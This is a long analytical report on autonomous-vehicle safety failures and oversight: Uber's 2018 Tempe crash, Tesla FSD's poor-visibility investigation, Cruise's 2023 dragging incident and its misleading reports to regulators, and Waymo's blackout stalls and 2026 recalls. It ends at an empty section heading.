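Even without the delay, the car would have hit Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that it was 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

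The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. It did so because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and the same Volvo model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's test car therefore probably had less protection against this crash than an ordinary Volvo.

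### One operator whom supervisors rarely checked

Because the car's braking was limited in these ways, Uber depended on the operator. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time.

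Uber prohibited phone use and told operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. A camera recorded them, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. It therefore knew that operators used their phones, but it checked too rarely to know how often.

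In autumn 2017, Uber also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, but the remaining operator had to do this as well as watch the road. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, or made the first less likely to watch a television show.

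The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's limited oversight of testing. This order of blame is open to dispute because, although the operator broke a clear rule, Uber had chosen a design that gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

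### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with revised software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's safety systems active. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

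Uber also returned to two operators and installed a camera system that monitored the driver's attention. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false detections after removing the delay. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at a maximum of 25 mph, whereas earlier tests had run at up to 45 mph. At lower speeds the software has more time to check an object, and unnecessary braking does less harm. The result therefore does not show that Uber could have removed the delay as easily on the Tempe route.

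### Why people stop watching

People tend to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people monitored several simulated industrial systems, and later evidence from air traffic control, aviation and shipping. Davies and Parasuraman had earlier found that people were worse at detecting failures when they were rarer.

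Better software can therefore weaken the human safeguard. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the driver misses 10% of these mistakes. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If engineers reduce the software's mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the more relaxed driver now misses half of them, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. The software is ten times more reliable, but the driver and software together are only twice as reliable.

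The Tempe crash only partly fits this pattern. The operator had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her over 800 miles of experience with the software there. But she put her phone in place before the trip began, and deliberately watching a show is different from gradually losing concentration. The crash supports stricter enforcement of the phone rule at least as much as it supports the research on complacency. That research comes mostly from control rooms, aircraft and laboratories, so it does not reliably estimate how much drivers' attention declines in today's cars.

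### Attention alerts and lockouts

Cars on sale to the public can steer, accelerate and brake under the driver's supervision. To check that drivers are paying attention, manufacturers use steering-wheel sensors that detect their hands or cameras that follow their head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually shows a message on the screen, then makes a sound. If the driver still does not respond, the car may slow down and stop. After repeated warnings, some systems disable themselves for the rest of the trip or longer.

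Such a lockout is a hard limit on the driver, while the earlier alerts are closer to soft limits. In the nearly three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A system that issued an alert after three seconds of looking down and a lockout after five alerts would have ended the autonomous drive before she looked down for the last time.

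Both kinds of sensor can miss inattention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or look at the road while thinking about something else. A lockout also has to hand control back safely, because it is triggered when the driver is not paying attention.

After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a system that requires driver supervision, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to improve how their cars detect and respond to driver disengagement. Most replied with plans or described work already under way. An Uber supervisor could review a report and retrain an operator, but a private owner has no supervisor, so keeping the driver attentive depends more on the alert and lockout.

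### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system relies on cameras, and Tesla began removing radar from it in 2021. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla also introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating this function in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The investigation also covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

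NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced this change or which cars had it.

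NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. In one, NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any tests of how this affected safety. A silent yellow message disturbs drivers less but is easier to miss. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes had caused the system to miss more real cases. Uber faced the same trade-off when it delayed hard braking.

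The letter also asks whether Tesla's publicity gives drivers an accurate idea of how attentive they must be. When a user asked on social media whether he could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A page on Tesla's website says FSD "Drives for You", with a note in smaller print that the driver must actively supervise it. An attention alert has to counter whatever drivers have concluded from such messages.

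Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but neither a reply nor a decision by NHTSA appears to have become public by mid-November. Much of the earlier evidence is also secret. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

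### Whether supervised driving reduces crashes

A driver supervising an automated system can have fewer crashes than one driving without it, even if they pay less attention than before, because the software does not get tired and the driver may notice hazards that it misses. Tesla says that using FSD under supervision makes driving safer.

The Tempe investigation offers some support for combining people and software, but in Volvo's simulation a person drove and automatic braking was the backup. With FSD, the software drives and the person is the backup, a role that research on complacency suggests people perform badly. Evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes therefore does not show that supervised automated driving prevents them.

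Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four of them were fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November. These totals include Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, as well as FSD, and they can rise just because people drive more miles with the systems on.

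Reporting problems make the totals harder to interpret. NHTSA (2025) opened a review of late crash reports from Tesla. Tesla blamed a data-collection fault, which it said it had fixed. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting.

A crash with the system switched on is not necessarily the software's fault either. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Tesla redacted the reasons for two other fatal crashes, which involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, according to Popa (2026), *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

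To compare crash rates, researchers need the number of miles driven in each mode. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these figures for every month since July 2024. Even with them, a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose cars using FSD crashed once every 5 million miles and manually driven cars once every 2 million. If people used FSD mainly on motorways, where manually driven cars also crashed once every 5 million miles, FSD would not have reduced crashes. A fair comparison would have to match the roads, weather, drivers and age of the cars. It would also need to count crashes that happened just after a driver took over, as NHTSA does by including any crash in which FSD was on during the previous 15 seconds.

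## Cruise in 2023, San Francisco in 2025 and stops that create hazards

A robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel to take over when its software cannot continue. The car has to reach a stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, on its own, sometimes with advice from remote assistance staff. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. A stopped car can block a fire engine. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped, then moved again to get out of traffic and dragged a woman along the road.

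### Stopping in lane, pulling over or driving on

Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), sorted faults in its cars into five "degraded states" according to how much driving ability remained. The engineering consultancy Exponent lists them in its technical review of the crash. Cruise (2024) commissioned the review and released it with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The right-hand column below is an inference from what each response involves.

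| State | Cruise's response | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep working until the end of the shift | That the fault does not affect driving |
| 2 | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair | Which limits make up for the fault |
| 3 | Pull over at the side of the road | Where the road's edge is, and that the way there is clear |
| 4 | Slow gradually while steering away from junctions and similar places | Where those places are, using only the backup software |
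| 5 | Stop quickly in lane | Very little, though a vehicle close behind may hit the car |

Stopping in lane needs the least information, so it suits a car that has lost most of its abilities, but it leaves the car blocking the lane. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep driving and needs an accurate picture of its surroundings, which it is least likely to have just after a collision.

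Cruise had separate rules for collisions. The software estimated how severe an impact was, partly from which side of the car was hit. If it judged the collision severe, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was; otherwise the car made an "outermost lane stop", which could mean driving on to get away from moving traffic.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green at Market Street in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

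| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | Cruise car starts to steer and brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | Car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect, with the car already moving |
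| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed, so it would have had to react instantly or respond earlier to the collision in the next lane. The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before they collided, it predicted paths for them consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the car's path.

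Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, which is plausible, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent also suggests that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation of the last moment the car could have braked in time, which was about two seconds after the Nissan hit her.

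The car's movement after it first stopped is much harder to defend. The software used its record of nearby objects from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which detected only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, and the rule for a side impact required an outermost lane stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed where it was, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Avoiding either error would apparently have kept the car still.

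Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because the collision rules already treated every object except a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent also found no sensor failure or software fault that could have contributed; the software applied its rule to a mistaken assessment of the collision.

A much cruder monitor ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor could work without identifying or locating her because it checked only whether the car was moving as it should.

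Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. On 2 October, staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second. He suspects that public pressure shaped the design, since the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic, including a long line of them in the North Beach district that August. Waiting would also have blocked a lane after many harmless bumps, which seems a minor drawback if staff answer within seconds.

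Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its recall report described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should stay put, for instance when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise's statement that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. That statement addresses one crash and gives little information about how the new software decided when it was safe to move after other collisions. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so the update never had a long record on public roads.

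### What Cruise told regulators

Information about the dragging spread slowly within Cruise. Its remote assistance contractors in Arizona had seen the car pulling over, but they reported a minor collision. Cruise did not raise the incident to its highest severity level until two hours later. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. Cruise then met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and wait for questions. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, nobody asked about the dragging, and Cruise did not bring it up. That afternoon the video played properly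 for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who watched it as many as six times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it.

The DMV learned of the movement from another agency. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise soon paused driverless operations everywhere. The company had kept its fleet running on the same collision rules for the three weeks before the pause. It also did not mention the dragging in its written reports to NHTSA until the third, a month after the crash.

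Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and coordination. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), notes that its clients included both Cruise and GM. A later criminal case cast more doubt on its conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had agreed to resolve a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise accepted a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company keeps to its terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

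The DMV could stop Cruise's whole fleet, but it depended on the company for the facts that would justify doing so. Cruise's silence therefore delayed this safeguard and also damaged the company's reputation.

### Dark traffic lights in December 2025

In 2023, the Cruise car moved when it should have waited for a human response. In San Francisco in 2025, robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo were left waiting because people could not respond to them quickly enough.

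On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). At its peak, the outage affected 130,000 electricity customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

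Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. In San Francisco, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

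Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which suggests the basic rule usually worked. But Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of cars that got stuck, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

The city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Parked cars don't need confirmations, so the pause also reduced staff workload. Afterwards, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood began an inquiry.

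Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The person handling a car at the back of a line cannot move it until someone else has moved the car at the front.

### A queue with invented numbers

A simple model shows how a remote assistance team that copes easily on most days can fail within minutes. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, and each asks for help about once an hour. Staff then receive 10 requests a minute. If eight people are on duty and a request takes 30 seconds on average, they can answer

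8 × 2 = 16 requests a minute

If the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under two seconds, and about five in six cars get an answer immediately.

Then the traffic lights fail across the whole service area, and each car needs a confirmation every ten minutes of driving, so requests jump to 60 a minute. If the requests were independent, that many would almost never arrive in one minute. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail or stop together because they share software, data or surroundings.

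At first, the number of stopped cars grows by 44 a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car sends no further requests. In the end, staff release 16 cars a minute and each drives for ten minutes before asking again, so

16 × 10 = 160 cars are moving, and 600 − 160 = 440 are stopped

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars stopped | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 173 | 11 minutes |
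| 10 | 278 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 418 | 26 minutes |
| Long run | 440 | 27.5 minutes |

Doubling the staff to 16 would still leave 280 cars stopped, with a wait of almost nine minutes. Answering 60 requests a minute takes at least 30 people, nearly four times the usual eight, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Eight people could keep up if each car sent a request no more than about once every 40 minutes.

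Conditions on real streets are worse than this model assumes. A stopped car holds up the robotaxis behind it, which may then send their own requests for help, and congestion could make each request take longer to resolve.

To reduce the number of requests, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes sense, because hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same request and one update could make many of them unnecessary. But it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution, and a mistake in the shared information would reach many cars at once. For example, if a car received a report that the signals in a district were dark when some were still working, it would need to rely on its cameras instead of the report.

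Waymo also said it would improve its emergency procedures and continue training first responders to deal with its cars, having already trained more than 25,000. A police officer who can move a stuck car doesn't have to wait for remote staff to get through a queue of other cars first.

### Gridlock after the fireworks in July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when crowds left a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded cars in and around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported around a dozen. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures.

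The December update did little to help here because the traffic lights were not the problem. Some cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. A stop in traffic is therefore stable only while the battery lasts. After that, a remote adviser can't get the car moving, and the company needs a roadside crew, which may have to get through the same traffic. A fleet operator could require a minimum battery level before sending cars to a large event, or keep them away altogether.

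A line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one at the corner of Lake and Arguello streets instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers further back took a while to realise that the whole line was stuck, then overtook the cars one by one. A person can guess that a motionless car ahead has broken down, but a robotaxi that treats it as queuing traffic will keep waiting. An operator that knows where all its cars are could tell the others that the first one is disabled.

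Making cars less likely to stop would ease such jams, but it has its own risks. The same night, two Waymos elsewhere in the city drove over lit fireworks. One was carrying a passenger, who filmed the sparks around her, and the other was empty and caught fire.

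## Waymo in 2026 and limits on where a fleet may drive

A robotaxi company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. It can bar the whole fleet from certain roads or suspend service in heavy rain long before its engineers have a fix. This narrows the cars' operational design domain (ODD). Waymo did this several times in 2026, on freeways and flood-prone roads. In November, one such limit failed within three days, and California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

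### From an incident to a restriction

Each car's monitors check what its sensors detect at that moment. Monitoring a fleet means collecting incident reports from thousands of cars and looking for a shared cause. Waymo learns of some incidents from its own field monitoring and of others from police citations or complaints. Its engineers look for the cause, and an internal Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or release new software ahead of schedule. The company's Safety Board decides whether the problem warrants a recall.

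A recall in these cases is mainly a formal report of a defect to NHTSA, because Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates their software remotely, without returning them to a garage. The report may come after the repair. In 2025, Waymo finished updating its cars' behaviour around school buses more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted a June 2026 recall as the fleet's sixth, and Waymo filed two more in November. While a defect remains, the main protection is therefore the committee's restriction, and the recall adds a public record.

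### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo first allowed its robotaxis on freeways in November 2025, in and around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The table's dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in. Most of the later dates come from press accounts of Waymo's November filing, including Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and a Reuters report in French on Boursorama, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

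| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | The committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
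| 25 June | Its cars start returning to freeways |
| 29 June | All driverless cars have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the approved driving conditions to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo halts driverless freeway rides in every state |
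| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

A spokesman for the California DMV dated the three-car incident to 5 November, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, but the table uses the date in Waymo's filing, 9 November. The DMV may have misdated the incident or meant an earlier one, which would be among the eight. An incident on 5 November would help explain why Waymo narrowed the driving conditions the next day. Either way, according to the filing, three cars entered closed lanes after that change.

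The April and May events had partly different causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they crossed from an open lane into an adjacent closed one because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo's April restriction was to last until the company had improved its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. Better information about planned closures should keep a car off a closed ramp, but it helps much less when a car moves through a gap in the cones to avoid something in its lane.

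The June software addressed both problems. It improved the recognition of work zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. The autumn events suggest that the remedy failed. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filing, attributes the eight events before 6 November to cars failing to correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The June update was supposed to fix a similar problem.

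The public accounts do not show whether the update made the cars safer, because they give only the number of events, not the number per closure passed. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, and the November recall covers its sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. More cars on more freeways will pass more closures, so the number of events could rise even if each car made fewer mistakes.

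### One car's mistake as a warning to the rest

The events came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, all seven in the Bay Area happened on another, and three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These failures are correlated because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure. Human drivers make such mistakes too, but one driver's error does not make another driver's more likely.

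A company can use this similarity to protect the rest of its fleet. When one car enters a closed lane, a central system could immediately bar the others from that stretch of road, before anyone finds the cause. Waymo's committee met quickly, the day after the five Phoenix events and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area, but that was too late to help the other cars driving on the day of the events. The recall report does not give the hour or exact place of each event, so nobody outside Waymo can work out how many such a rule would have prevented.

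Clusters also make it hard to judge when a fleet can safely return. In the spring, 12 of the 13 events that Waymo listed fell on two days, four weeks apart. A quiet month could mean that the software had improved, or only that the cars had not met the kind of closure that leads to these events. In the 37 days to 6 November there were eight events, or about one every four and a half days. If events came independently at that steady rate instead of in clusters, two weeks without one would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so a quiet fortnight would be fairly good evidence of improvement.

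In June, Waymo's cars began returning to freeways nine days after the company started installing the new software. Its engineers presumably tested the update in simulation and on closed or supervised drives, and they may have learned more from those tests than from nine days on the road. A company can rely less on such tests if it first returns a few cars to a few roads, because the first mistakes would then involve fewer vehicles.

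### Narrow and broad restrictions

The limit that Waymo set on 6 November was meant to let its cars keep driving on freeways while reducing their exposure to closed lanes, so it depended on knowing where those lanes were. Road crews can start early, finish late or move their cones, which can make a list of closures wrong, and a car that fails to recognise a closure cannot correct the mistake.

A ban on all freeway driving needs only a map and the car's position, so it is much less likely to fail than the selective limit, but it stops thousands of trips that would have gone well. It may also move some of the risk to city streets, where the car passes more pedestrians and junctions. Starting with the selective limit was reasonable if Waymo thought the problem was small and well understood. After two earlier restrictions and a software update, Waymo had less reason to be confident of that.

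Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November, and by then its interim remedy covered all 4,488 vehicles, according to Tiền Phong. California's ban also took effect on 11 November. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV imposed it by changing Waymo's deployment permit. The agency cited the three-car incident near Burlingame and another on a San Francisco freeway, where a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police. The officers were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the cars behind it.

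The company and the state restricted freeway driving on the same day, but Waymo can lift its own restriction whenever it likes. The DMV's restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV said, according to CBS News, that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions for similar incidents in May. That history is a good reason to give the decision to lift a restriction to someone other than the company, which loses revenue every day its cars stay off the freeway. The DMV still has to judge evidence that Waymo supplies, and it had trouble getting the facts in the Cruise case.

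Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This lets it collect more data on closures while a person is ready to intervene, although the Tempe crash showed how much this safeguard depends on that person paying attention. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

### Floods, school buses and a police officer

Three of Waymo's other recalls involved failures at different stages. The last column gives the first limit or software update that Waymo is known to have introduced for each.

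| Situation | What failed | First known event | First protective step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Response | 20 April 2026 | Limits on weather and roads, the same day |
| Stopped school buses | Response, and later the remedy | 22 September 2025 | New software, from 5 November 2025 |
| Officer directing traffic | Memory | 8 May 2026 | New software, from mid-September 2026 |

Waymo responded fastest to the flooding, where it could use weather data and maps to predict roughly when and where the danger would arise. A school bus or a police officer can appear on almost any street, so a limit on which roads the cars may use would have to cover much of the city. Waymo could still have kept its cars away from schools when buses run, though it would have served fewer people during the morning rush. Its school-bus filing mentions no such limit during the six weeks before the new software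 arrived.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Slowing down was the wrong response. It is sensible for a puddle, and it avoids a sudden stop in front of faster traffic, but it does not help if the water is too deep to cross at any speed. The software needed a threshold of uncertainty about the depth above which the car would stop or turn back.

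That day Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA treated this as a temporary measure and, in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. The limits may not have been enough, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets. A weather limit depends on forecasts and maps that identify the right streets, as the selective freeway limit depended on knowing which lanes were closed.

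**School buses.** Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. As with Power Peg at Knight Capital, a change in one part of the software had made an older feature dangerous.

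Waymo found the earliest known case through field monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. All affected cars had the new software by 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour but linked it to 12 police citations. Monitoring had therefore worked in that it led to a cause and a specific fix.

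The violations continued. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district had listed 19, at least five of them after Waymo told the district that the problem was fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another violation in Austin, on 12 January 2026. This time the car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading students with its stop arms out.

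The software update may well have worked that morning, since the car had stopped and was waiting. The human check failed when a wrong answer released the car, which would have been safer waiting. The earlier trouble with remote assistance, during San Francisco's power cut, was slow answers. For a question like this one, the company could require a second person to confirm a "No", because a mistaken "No" can endanger a child, while a mistaken "Yes" only delays the car.

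In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is strong evidence that the wider problem persisted, but weaker evidence that the update made no difference, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. To compare the two periods fairly, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each.

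On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Cross-traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car's software did not keep the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

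A car that keeps an officer's instruction longer may still be following it after the officer has left without waving the car on. It needs a way to tell that the order no longer applies, such as seeing the officer walk away or asking remote assistance. Waymo finished its update on 6 November and knows of only one collision caused by this fault. The company reported the defect to NHTSA on 19 November, along with the problem involving closed freeway lanes.

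### A low crash rate and a recurring defect

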